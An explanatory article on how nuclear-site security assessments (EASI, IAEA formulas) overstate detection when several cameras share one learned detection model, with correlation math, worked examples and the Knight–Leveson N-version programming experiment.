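# Common-mode failure when many security cameras run one shared detection model

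## How a security assessment combines several sensors into one probability

A security assessment of a nuclear site estimates, among other things, how likely the defenders are to notice an intruder and get there in time. In an invented example, the route to the target passes three cameras in turn, and each camera feeds software that raises an alarm when it recognises a person. In tests, each camera misses one intruder in ten. The assessor multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.1 and reports that all three miss one intruder in a thousand, even though they all run the same software.

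The multiplication is right if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss at the first camera leaves the chance of a miss at the second at one in ten. Identical software gives a reason to doubt that. Whatever made the intruder hard to recognise in the first picture may still be there in the second, and the second copy of the software will process it exactly as the first did. Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail from one shared cause, such as a power cut that takes out a camera and a radio link. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the components also fail in the same way, as when three cameras running the same software miss the same person. The size of the error in the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on how strongly the misses are correlated.

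### Detection, delay and response

The standard international guidance is the *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 2021. It divides the work of a protection system into detection, delay and response. Detection begins when a sensor reacts and ends when an operator has judged the alarm genuine. Delay comes mostly from fences, walls and doors. Response is the arrival of people who can stop the intruder. Only delay after detection gives them more time to arrive. A thick wall that the intruder crosses before reaching the first sensor doesn't help, because nobody has called the response force yet.

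Assessors treat an intruder's path to a target as a sequence of areas, barriers and sensors. At each sensor, they compare the time the intruder still needs to complete the attack with the time the response force needs to arrive. Detection at that sensor is timely if the force needs less time. The last sensor on the path where detection is timely is called the critical detection point, and an alarm from any sensor after it comes too late.

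The quantity that the assessor wants is the probability of interruption: the chance that the response force gets the alert and arrives before the intruder finishes. For a path with $K$ timely sensors the IAEA gives

$$P_I = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1 - P_{D_i}),$$

where $P_{D_i}$ is the detection probability of sensor $i$. Each factor $1 - P_{D_i}$ is a miss probability, the product is the chance that every timely sensor misses, and one minus the product is the chance that at least one of them does not. If the first two cameras in the example are timely and the third is too close to the target, the formula gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The third camera drops out of the calculation altogether.

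The IAEA calculates detection probability by multiplying the probability of sensing, which is the chance that a sensor reacts, by the chance that the operator assesses the alarm correctly. In the three-camera example the operator never errs, so 0.9 is both the probability of sensing and the probability of detection. The agency also warns that nobody can assign a fixed detection probability to a type of sensor, whatever the manufacturer says. The value changes with the installation, the settings, the weather, the age of the equipment and the skill of the intruder, so a figure like 0.9 applies only to the conditions in which it was measured.

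### EASI, step by step

The IAEA formula treats each sensor as either timely or useless. An older method, Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), divides the two less sharply. Sandia Laboratories, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, developed it in the 1970s. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presents it as a simple technique for a hand-held programmable calculator. *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67* (Sasser, 1977), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the method in full, with programs for five Hewlett-Packard calculators.

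The calculation starts with the alarm. For each sensor,

$$P(A) = P(D)\,P(C),$$

where $P(D)$ is the probability that the sensor detects the intruder and $P(C)$ is the probability that word of it reaches the response force. $P(A)$ is the probability of an alarm in the sense that matters here, one that the responders hear about.

Next comes the race. Let $t_a$ be the time that the intruder still needs when the alarm goes off, and $t_r$ the time that the force needs to respond. The force wins if the margin $x = t_a - t_r$ is zero or more. Sasser takes both times to follow normal distributions, independent of each other, so the margin is normal too. Its mean $\mu$ is the difference of the two means and its variance $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the two variances. The probability that the force arrives in time, given an alarm, is then the chance that $x$ is not negative, and the calculator approximates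 it by

$$P(R|A) \approx \frac{e^{1.7\mu/\sigma}}{1 + e^{1.7\mu/\sigma}}.$$

Suppose, for example, $\sigma$ is one minute at every camera. If the force has on average 1 minute 44 seconds to spare after an alarm at the first camera, it arrives in time with probability 0.95. An average of 49 seconds to spare at the second camera gives 0.80. If the force is on average 49 seconds too late after an alarm at the third, it still arrives in time with probability 0.20, because the times vary. The IAEA's yes-or-no rule would count the first two cameras as timely and ignore the third.

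The last step adds up the ways in which the defenders can succeed:

$$P(I) = P(R|A_1)P(A_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} P(R|A_i)\,P(A_i) \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \bigl(1 - P(A_j)\bigr).$$

Here $P(I)$ is the probability of interruption and $n$ is the number of sensors, which are numbered in the order the intruder meets them. $A_i$ is an alarm from sensor $i$, and $j$ runs over the sensors before it. Each term after the first covers the case where all the earlier sensors fail to raise an alarm, sensor $i$ raises one, and the force then arrives in time.

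With perfect communication, $P(C) = 1$, each camera in the example has $P(A) = 0.9$, and the terms are these:

| Camera | Every earlier camera misses | This camera raises the alarm | The force arrives in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.072 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.0018 |

The sum is 0.929. This is lower than 0.999, the chance that at least one camera raises an alarm, because the force sometimes arrives too late even after an alarm. The first camera supplies more than nine tenths of the total. The other two matter only for the intruders it missed, and the table's second column gives the assessor's figure for how many of them are left.

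### The assumption inside the product

That column comes from the product $\prod (1 - P(A_j))$. Sasser states explicitly that the intruder's remaining time is independent of the response time, and that the barrier delays and transit times are independent of one another. He makes no such statement for the sensors. But if each $P(A_j)$ is the value a test of that sensor alone would give, the product is correct only when a miss at one sensor does not change the probability of a miss at the next.

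The calculator programs make the assumption almost tangible. The user enters the tasks starting from the target and working outwards, and the machine keeps a single running value of $P(I)$. At each new sensor it computes

$$P(I)_{\text{new}} = P(R|A)\,P(A) + \bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr)\,P(I)_{\text{old}}.$$

For the three cameras, the display would show 0.18, then 0.738, then 0.9288. At each step, the previous value applies to an intruder who has just got past the sensor being entered, and the program uses it unchanged. With only one memory register, the program cannot account for the possibility that an intruder missed by the first camera is the kind the second will also miss.

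The formula is exact even for sensors that fail together if $P(A_2)$ means the chance that the second camera raises an alarm on an intruder whom the first has missed, $P(A_3)$ means the same for an intruder whom the first two have missed, and so on. The ordinary rules of probability then give the same sum without assuming independence. Bennett comes close to asking for these conditional probabilities when he warns that the method is only as useful as the user's ability to find data that reflect the conditions created by the intruder's sequence of actions. But a tester who sends people past one camera and counts the alarms measures how often that camera detects intruders in general. That is the 0.9 in the example and the figure that goes into the calculator.

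Communication raises a similar difficulty because EASI applies the same $P(C)$ independently at every sensor on the path. A radio that failed to carry the first alarm is therefore treated as just as likely to carry the second as if the first had gone through. By contrast, in the event tree that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency drew for the method (JAEA, 2014), only an undetected intruder moves on to the next branch, and a detection that never reaches the response force ends the sequence in failure. The two versions agree when $P(C) = 1$.

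None of this was a serious defect for EASI's purpose, which Sasser describes as quick, "first cut" evaluation. He leaves out any fight that may follow the responders' arrival. His test problem, which users could run to check that they had typed the program in correctly, has a closed-circuit camera with a detection probability of only 0.3, followed by two door alarms at 0.97 each. The response takes four minutes on average, communication succeeds nine times in ten, and $P(I)$ is 0.712. The last door alarm adds almost nothing to this figure because the intruder needs only six more seconds to finish when it sounds. A camera and a door alarm have little in common, so multiplying their miss probabilities was probably a fair approximation. That approximation is harder to justify for two alarms of the same make, and harder still for three copies of one program.

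Later versions kept the core of the method. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* moved it to the IBM personal computer and let the analyst see how sensitive the answer was to each input, still for one path at a time. The Japanese researchers objected that EASI treats $P(D)$ and $P(C)$ as known exactly. They replaced the single values with probability distributions, ran 5,000 trials on an invented facility with ten barriers, and obtained a spread of values for $P(I)$. This represents the uncertainty in each input better, but it does not by itself account for misses that tend to happen together, because the tree still multiplies one miss probability by the next.

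Current guidance still multiplies probabilities together, but it covers more paths. The IAEA tells assessors to compute the probability of interruption, $P_I$, for every credible path to a target and to judge the design by the lowest value. In its example, two ways through an outer layer and four through an inner one make eight paths. The assessor then multiplies $P_I$ by the probability that the responders defeat the intruder to get a figure for the system as a whole. The passage introducing the formula for $P_I$ does not state independence as a condition, though the agency recommends combining different types of sensor elsewhere in the handbook.

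Assessors have a practical reason to multiply the miss probabilities of individual sensors, because a modest test of each sensor is enough for the calculation, while testing the sensors together would take far more trials. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026), written for Sandia, summarises trials of a new perimeter system in which testers made 35 attempts in each of four styles of movement. The system detected every attempt, which supports a sensing probability of at least 92 percent for each style, at 95 percent confidence. By the same logic, showing that three cameras together miss no more than one intruder in a thousand would take about 3,000 staged intrusions, with at least one camera detecting each.

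### What a learned detector is

The software in the example is a learned detector, a program that recognises people or vehicles in video using a model trained on images that people have labelled. The model is a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the output agrees with the labels. Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues at Sandia describe one arrangement in which a convolutional neural network (a type of model suited to images) examines the video frame by frame and further algorithms then evaluate the sequence of frames. This is attractive because weather, animals and moving plants set off fewer nuisance alarms, which can overwhelm the operators in an alarm station. In *Physical security assessment with convolutional neural network transfer learning*, Stubbs, Birch and colleagues (2017) retrained an existing image network on the kinds of target that a guard cares about, which cut the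 training time considerably.

Microwave and fence sensors are much simpler than a learned detector. A microwave sensor responds to a change in a beam and a fence sensor to movement of the fence, and each raises an alarm when that one physical signal crosses a set level. JAEA accordingly draws $P(D)$ as the share of signal-plus-noise that lies above the threshold. An engineer can say fairly well what such a sensor responds to. A learned detector also has a threshold, but it applies to a score that the model computes from the whole picture, using a rule that no engineer wrote down. Which people it scores low depends on its training images, and nobody can extract a complete list of those people from the model.

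The other difference is how closely the copies match. Two microwave sensors of the same make share a design, so they are not perfectly independent, but an installer aligns each one separately and each ages under its own site conditions. Two cameras may also differ in alignment and aging, but they run the same model with identical parameters.

Learned detection also changes a camera's role in the calculation. In the IAEA's description of a protection system, sensors raise alarms and cameras let the operator see what caused them. Once software analyzes the video and raises alarms itself, the camera becomes a sensor, with its own detection probability and its own factor in the product.

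### How far nuclear sites use them

Little information is public, and most of it concerns trials. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes the adoption of AI across all uses in nuclear power as "nascent", with pilot projects and limited deployment. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Lackner and Zarka, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 20 specialists in Vienna, reports that the industry is "increasingly exploring" AI combined with networked sensors. It describes better perimeter monitoring as a possible benefit. The IAEA reports that AI already helps its own inspectors review surveillance footage, but they use it to verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, not to protect sites from intruders.

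Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, collected the views of 15 experts from US national laboratories. A majority chose physical security monitoring, including video surveillance, perimeter detection and alarm assessment, as a priority. One expert, who had led an evaluation of commercial video analytics against simulated intrusions, reported that comparing detection rates across products requires careful methods. The experts recommended starting with small pilots, and several saw a need for standard ways to evaluate these systems.

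The best-documented system is Deliberate Motion Analytics, which Sandia developed with a small company, Management Sciences Inc. It combines the outputs of several sensors, such as radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras with video analytics, and raises an alarm when the combined track shows something moving purposefully towards the site. Its sensors are therefore more varied than three cameras sharing one model. In *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, Russell (2025) lists reports, published between 2022 and 2024, on pilot deployments at three US nuclear power plants. He says most of the code is still in development. He also says that after the NRC saw the test results in July 2024, it wanted a further assessment to look for weaknesses the tests had not revealed. As of April 2026, Russell expected that assessment to finish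 in June and the commercial version to be ready in September 2028, and Sandia was still seeking acceptance from regulators.

This record is weak evidence about what sites run. Operators keep their protection details confidential, and in the plan, Russell anticipates that any weaknesses the assessment finds will be classified. An operator already using one learned detector on every camera would have no reason to disclose it.

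US rules may soon leave more room for such systems. In June, the NRC (2026) proposed letting nuclear power plants rely on surveillance and illumination technology instead of following the current detailed rules on lighting and surveillance, provided that they can detect and assess intrusions at all times. The passage on detection does not mention AI. An inspector can check the currently required lighting level with a meter. A plant that takes the new option would instead have to meet a performance standard, and it would need some way to show that its sensors together do so.

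## What correlated misses do to the calculation

A plant that has to show how its sensors perform together needs to know the probability that all of them miss the same intruder. Testing one sensor at a time does not measure this. Even if the cameras on two paths all have the same individual miss rate, the share of intruders who get past all the cameras undetected can be a hundred times higher on one path than on the other.

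### What independence means

Two sensors are independent if

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses}).$$

If two sensors are independent, the second misses the same share of the intruders who got past the first as it does of intruders in general. Three sensors are independent if the probability of a joint miss equals the product of the individual miss rates, both for every pair and for all three together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic define independent errors of neural networks in the same way in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021).

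Equal detection probabilities don't make two cameras independent. Suppose two cameras each miss ten of the same hundred staged intrusions. Both have a detection probability of 0.9, whether they missed the same ten intrusions or twenty different ones between them, because the figure depends only on how many each camera missed. Cameras with quite different detection probabilities can also be independent.

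People also confuse independence with physical separateness. Putting cameras on separate poles, with their own cables and power supplies, removes some ways they can fail together but leaves others. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia, lists manufacturing history, location, humidity, temperature and fire among the causes that can affect several components at once. A shared detection model is another such cause. The report also notes that analysts who know dependence matters sometimes ignore it because they have no data on it.

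### Two sensors

To put a number on dependence, let $X_1$ be 1 if the first sensor misses and 0 if it raises an alarm, and define $X_2$ in the same way for the second. Suppose each sensor misses with probability $p$. The product $X_1X_2$ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability that both miss. Under independence that average would be $p^2$. The miss correlation $\rho$ is the excess over $p^2$, divided by $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single sensor's outcome:

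$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) uses the same formula for borrowers who default together. For a pair of yes-or-no outcomes, $\rho = 0$ is equivalent to independence, and $\rho = 1$ means that the two always miss together. Values in between can be pictured as the second camera copying the first camera's result with probability $\rho$ and otherwise making an independent attempt. Both then miss with probability $\rho p + (1-\rho)p^2$, which is the same formula rearranged.

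With $p = 0.1$ the formula gives:

| Miss correlation ρ | Both cameras miss | Second misses, given that the first missed | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 10 |

If each camera misses one intruder in ten, a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the chance that both miss, because $p^2$ is so small. When $p$ is small, the formula is close to $p^2 + \rho p$, as Gottschalk and colleagues point out, and multiplying is roughly right only if $\rho$ is about as small as $p$. The relative error is therefore larger for better cameras with the same $\rho$. When $\rho$ is 0.3, the chance that both miss is about 31 times $p^2$ if each camera misses one intruder in a hundred, but 3.7 times $p^2$ if each misses one in ten.

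If the miss probabilities differ, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

as in *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017). Here $\rho$ can no longer reach 1, because sensors that miss different numbers of people cannot always miss together. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, give the limits. For miss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, the largest possible correlation is about 0.69, and at that value the better sensor never misses anyone whom the other catches. An assessor who reads 0.69 as "fairly strong" would be badly wrong about that pair.

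### Bounds that need no correlation at all

Some limits hold whatever the dependence. An intruder who gets past every sensor has in particular got past the best one, so the chance that all miss can never exceed the smallest single miss probability. There is a lower limit too. For $n$ sensors,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - (n-1)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all miss}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n).$$

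Ferson and colleagues illustrate this with two circles inside a square of area one. The circles have areas of 0.29 and 0.22, which represent the probabilities of two events, and their overlap represents the probability that both happen. The overlap can be anything from zero, if the circles are separate, to 0.22, if the smaller lies wholly inside the larger. It is 0.29 × 0.22, or 0.0638, only if the events are independent, and the sizes of the circles give no reason to assume that they are.

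The probability that all three cameras miss an intruder lies between 0 and 0.1. The assessor's 0.001 is very near the bottom of that range, so assuming independence without checking it is much more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it. The upper bound also means that when any single alarm is enough, adding a sensor cannot make it easier to pass them all, however strongly its misses correlate with the rest. Systems that take a majority vote have no such guarantee. Fiondella and Zeephongsekul (2016), in *Trivariate Bernoulli distribution with application to software fault tolerance*, studied software that fails when a majority of its versions fail on the same input. Correlated failures made it less reliable, though often still more reliable than the best single version.

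### Why pairs are not enough

Measuring $\rho$ for each pair of three cameras does not give an assessor enough information to calculate the probability they want, that all three miss. The cameras have eight possible outcomes, from all three raising an alarm to all three missing. The probabilities of these outcomes must add up to one and match the three single-camera miss probabilities and the three pairwise ones. That makes seven equations for eight unknowns, which leaves the probability that all three miss undetermined.

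With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.3$ for every pair, the probability that all three cameras miss can be anything from 0 to 0.037. Any two cameras miss together 3.7 percent of the time. When they do, the third always catches the intruder at the lower extreme and always misses at the upper. Even if every pair has $\rho = 0$, all three can still miss together as often as one time in a hundred, which is ten times the product $p^3$.

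Adding cameras widens the gap between the number of unknowns and the number of equations. Ten cameras have 1,024 possible outcomes, but the single and pairwise figures supply only 56 equations. Wong and Ben Chaouch treat the outcome probabilities as unknowns in a linear program, which either finds a set that fits or proves that none exists, and they stress that the solution is generally not unique. Fontana and colleagues address the same problem in banking, where the default rate and the correlation between two defaults don't determine how often many borrowers default at once. They treat the borrowers as interchangeable, so that any two are related in the same way, and calculate the full range of possible losses. Gottschalk and colleagues make the solution unique for three redundant networks by adding one more correlation, between a joint failure of the first two and a failure of the third.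 That correlation is hard to measure because joint failures are rare.

### A miss probability that varies from intrusion to intrusion

The alternative is to assume that misses coincide because some intrusions are harder to detect than others. Each intrusion then has its own miss probability, $q$, which is the same at every camera. It is close to zero if the model can easily recognise the person in that light and clothing, and large if recognition is hard. Because the cameras see the person from different angles and at different moments, we also assume that their misses are independent for a given intrusion. The probability that all $n$ cameras miss that intrusion is then $q^n$, and the probability across all intrusions is the average of $q^n$.

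The correlation comes from averaging over intrusions that differ in difficulty. Since $q$ has average $p$, the average of $q^2$ is $p^2$ plus the variance of $q$. Comparing this with the two-sensor formula shows that the variance is $\rho p(1-p)$. If every intrusion were equally hard, the variance and the correlation would both be zero.

To get a figure for three cameras the model needs a shape for the spread of $q$. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. (The beta-factor of reliability engineering is a different model, despite its name.) Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed it for programs that several teams write to one specification and that may fail on the same inputs. The parameters follow from the two quantities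 already in hand:

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

Setting $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.3$ gives $a \approx 0.233$ and $b = 2.1$. With these values, the miss probability varies widely between intrusions. It is below 1 percent for more than two fifths of them and above one half for about one in twenty.

The beta distribution also makes the calculation easy. After $k$ cameras in a row have missed, the next one misses with probability $(a+k)/(a+b+k)$. For the three cameras these chances are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.515, so

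$$P(\text{all three miss}) = 0.10 \times 0.37 \times 0.515 \approx 0.019.$$

Each miss is evidence that the intruder is one the shared model has trouble detecting, so the next camera becomes more likely to miss too. For the same reason, each added camera helps less than the one before. Ten cameras of this kind would all miss about one intruder in 480, which is worse than the assessor's figure of 0.001, or one in 1,000, for three independent cameras.

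The figure of 0.019 depends somewhat on the choice of a beta curve. Any other spread of $q$ with the same average and correlation gives a figure between 0.014 and 0.033. At the low end, 27 percent of intrusions have a miss probability of 0.37, and every camera detects the rest. At the high end, every camera misses about 3 percent of intrusions, and each camera misses 7 percent of the others. So if the cameras share a common $q$, the true figure is 14 to 33 times the product, and the beta curve gives a result towards the low end of that range. The common $q$ is a simplification, since neighbouring cameras probably have more similar views than distant ones.

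A popular way to simulate correlated misses is to draw correlated values from a normal distribution and count a miss whenever a value falls below a threshold. The misses are then less correlated than the values, so an assessor who enters a measured $\rho$ as the correlation of the values will simulate misses that are too weakly correlated. In a trial by Wong and Ben Chaouch, a setting of 0.4 for two events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 produced outcomes with a correlation of 0.212, about half the intended value.

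### EASI without the assumption

EASI multiplies miss probabilities in order to find how often each sensor is the first to raise an alarm. Working with those first-alarm probabilities directly avoids the assumption. Let $S_i$ be the probability that none of the first $i$ sensors raises an alarm, with $S_0 = 1$. The first alarm comes from sensor $i$ with probability $S_{i-1} - S_i$, and

$$P(I) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(R|A_i)\,(S_{i-1} - S_i).$$

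Independence makes $S_i$ a product, and the formula turns back into the original one. With the beta model at $\rho = 0.3$, the successive values of $S_i$ for the three cameras are 0.1, 0.037 and 0.019. The arrival chances are the same as before:

| Camera | First alarm here, if independent | First alarm here, ρ = 0.3 | The force arrives in time | Contribution, if independent | Contribution, ρ = 0.3 |
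|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Second | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.80 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| Third | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The probability of interruption falls only from 0.929 to 0.909, despite a nineteenfold error in the chance that all three cameras miss. The first camera supplies most of the total, and correlation doesn't change its contribution because no sensor comes before it. The third camera contributes more than before, since more intruders reach it undetected, but by then the response force usually can't arrive in time.

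If the force would arrive in time after any of the three alarms, $P(I)$ is one minus the chance that all three cameras miss, and correlation lowers it from 0.999 to 0.981. The drop is about as large as before, but failures become 19 times as frequent, and three cameras are not enough for a designer who needs 0.999. With cameras that miss half the time, and the same $\rho$, $P(I)$ falls from 0.875 to 0.763. Half of all intruders pass the first of these cameras. If misses were independent, the other two would stop three quarters of those intruders, but in the beta model they stop only a little over half. Dependence matters most where detection depends on later sensors catching intruders that earlier ones missed, and least where one good, early sensor provides nearly all the detection.

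The rewritten formula, like ordinary EASI, assumes that the force's chance of arriving in time after an alarm at a given sensor doesn't depend on which intruders reach that sensor. This assumption may be false. If slow movement makes people harder to detect, for instance, the intruders who pass the first camera are slower than average and leave the force more time. The error could make the estimate too high or too low.

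### How the ranking of designs can change

Assessors often use these calculations to choose between designs. Wrongly assuming independence can change that choice because the error affects some designs more than others. For example, a cheaper-looking alternative to the three cameras might combine one of the same cameras with an independent sensor of another kind that has a detection probability of 0.95. If all alarms in both designs are timely, the probability that both devices in the alternative miss is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The probability that all three cameras miss is 0.001 under independence, a fifth of the alternative's, but 0.019 at $\rho = 0.3$, nearly four times the alternative's.

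The two designs perform equally well at a correlation of only about 0.1, so dependence far too weak to notice in a modest set of trials is enough to reverse the choice between them. Multiplying the miss rates accounts for the number of sensors but not for the differences between them, so it tends to favour buying more of the same.

The alternative's figure of 0.005 also assumes independence, and a shared cause such as a power failure could invalidate it. But some conclusions hold even with a fair amount of correlation. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a set of US military design criteria, includes an academic example in which two sensors, a fibre-optic one on the fence and a buried cable, each miss 5 percent of intruders. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.25 percent, which meets a requirement of 99 percent detection. The pair would still meet it at any correlation up to about 0.16.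 An assessor can calculate this limit without knowing $\rho$, then judge whether the sensors' correlation could plausibly exceed it.

### One communication link, counted several times

The problem is older than learned detectors, because EASI also treats communication as independent at every sensor, with probability $P(C)$ of success. Suppose one radio link serves the whole site and either works or fails for an entire intrusion. If it works nine times in ten, the responders receive no alarm in one intrusion out of ten, no matter how many sensors detect the intruder, so $P(I)$ cannot exceed 0.9.

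*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an invented theft with five sensors and a communication probability of 0.9. The calculator treats the link as working or failing independently for each sensor, and gives a probability of interruption of 0.910, which is higher than the communication probability. If the link instead either works or fails for the whole intrusion, with the other inputs unchanged, the result is 0.874. Independent failures would be more realistic for a link that drops out for a few seconds and recovers.

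Their example also counts one camera twice. The thief crosses the same open ground on the way in and on the way out, and Bennett and Sasser enter the closed-circuit camera that covers it as both Sensor 1 and Sensor 5, each with a detection probability of 0.3. The method then multiplies the two miss probabilities as if they were independent. This hardly affects the answer here, because at the second crossing the thief is about a minute from escaping and the response force needs four minutes to arrive. Still, the two entries have more in common than three cameras with the same software do, since they share a lens, a location and an intruder.

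JAEA instead defines $P(C)$ as the chance that a guard interprets the alarm correctly. It is doubtful that a guard's judgments are independent from one alarm to the next either, though the direction of the correlation is less clear. A guard who has attributed one alarm to an animal may do the same with the next. But a second alarm a minute later might make the guard suspicious, in which case an error on the first makes an error on the second less likely.

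### When correlation is negative

The suspicious guard is an example of negative correlation, in which a failure at one point makes a failure at the next less likely. Designers of security systems have reason to look for it. *Addressing the dependency problem in access security system architecture design* (1996), which deals with systems such as airport checkpoints, reported that the literature had no results on dependence between devices, and set out which kinds of dependence are desirable. It considered both misses and false alarms, for which the desirable kind can differ. When one camera's alarm is enough to alert the operator, positive correlation among false alarms is welcome, because cameras that all react to the same swaying branch disturb the operator on fewer occasions than cameras that raise false alarms at different times.

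Two sensors with opposite weaknesses can miss the same intruder less often than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose one misses 18 percent of intruders by day and 2 percent by night, the other does the reverse, and intrusions are equally common at both times. Each sensor misses 10 percent overall. If their misses are independent at any given time of day, both miss with probability 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.0036, compared with 0.01 if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is about −0.07. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* analyzes programs built to the same specification mathematically and similarly finds that developing the versions by diverse methods makes several less likely to fail at once.

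If two sensors each miss one intruder in ten, $\rho$ cannot fall below about −0.11, at which point they never miss together. The probability that both miss is 0.01 under independence, so negative correlation can lower it by at most 0.01, while positive correlation can raise it by up to 0.09. For cameras with a common $q$, $\rho$ cannot be negative, because the variance of $q$ is never negative.

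## Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers studied coincident failures, in which several programs fail on the same input, long before cameras used learned detectors. In the 1970s, Chen and Avizienis proposed protecting software with redundancy and voting, as engineers already did with hardware. Exact copies of a program would all contain the same mistakes, so separate teams would each write a version from the same requirements without talking to each other. A computer would run all N versions on every input, and a voter would select the majority's answer. Chen and Avizienis called this N-version programming.

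With three versions, the vote goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, this happens on about three inputs in a million. Almost all of the promised gain comes from multiplying failure rates, as in the calculation for the three cameras. The cameras are in a worse position because they run one program on several pictures instead of several programs on one input.

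By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Earlier experiments had found shared faults, but none was designed to test whether the versions failed independently.

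### Twenty-seven versions and a million inputs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. In their experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a program for an imaginary missile defence. The program reads radar echoes, given as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It first checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then combines the answers by a set of rules. For every input it must produce 241 yes-or-no results. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the 241 was wrong or the program crashed.

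The students all worked in Pascal from one specification, which came from an earlier project and which Knight and Leveson had cleaned up. They could consult any books but not each other. Each student got 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common test would have removed the same faults from all of them.

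All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already run several million cases in the earlier project, supplied the correct answers. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million of them would equal about 20 years of service.

Taken one at a time, the programs were good. Six never failed. The average version failed 702 times in the million, and the worst 9,656 times, or slightly less than 1 percent. (A program that bad still has about one chance in seven of passing 200 random tests.)

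To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's own failure rate $p_i$ and calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input:

$$P_0 = \prod_{i=1}^{27}(1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{27} p_i \prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j), \qquad P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1.$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability that no version fails and $P_1$ the probability that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, the model predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, but there were 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

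The gap is much wider for larger groups. If the versions failed independently, three or more would fail together about once in two million inputs. Three or more actually failed together on 704 of one million inputs, and on two of those inputs eight of the 27 versions failed.

Some pairs of programs failed together about as often as they could. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on 936 inputs in total, so if their failures were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one input. The correlation between their failures is 0.59, the highest possible given their failure rates.

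### Shared mistakes, and different mistakes with the same effect

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. Some occurred in only one program, such as a function that, on one path, never received a value and returned whatever was in memory. But about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and all the shared faults they had examined appeared in programs from both universities.

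Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the programs worked to limited precision, and in borderline cases the two comparisons give different answers. This fault produced between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but more than one version failed on the same input only eight times. The failures from a mistake in geometry overlapped more. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those values. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

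Similar mistakes don't have to produce similar failures, and programs with unrelated mistakes can still fail on the same inputs. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) explains one way this happens. Suppose an output is "yes" if any of several conditions holds. A program that gets one condition wrong will still give the right output unless all the other conditions are false. A second program with an unrelated error in a different condition will also be right most of the time, and its error tends to show on the same inputs as the first program's.

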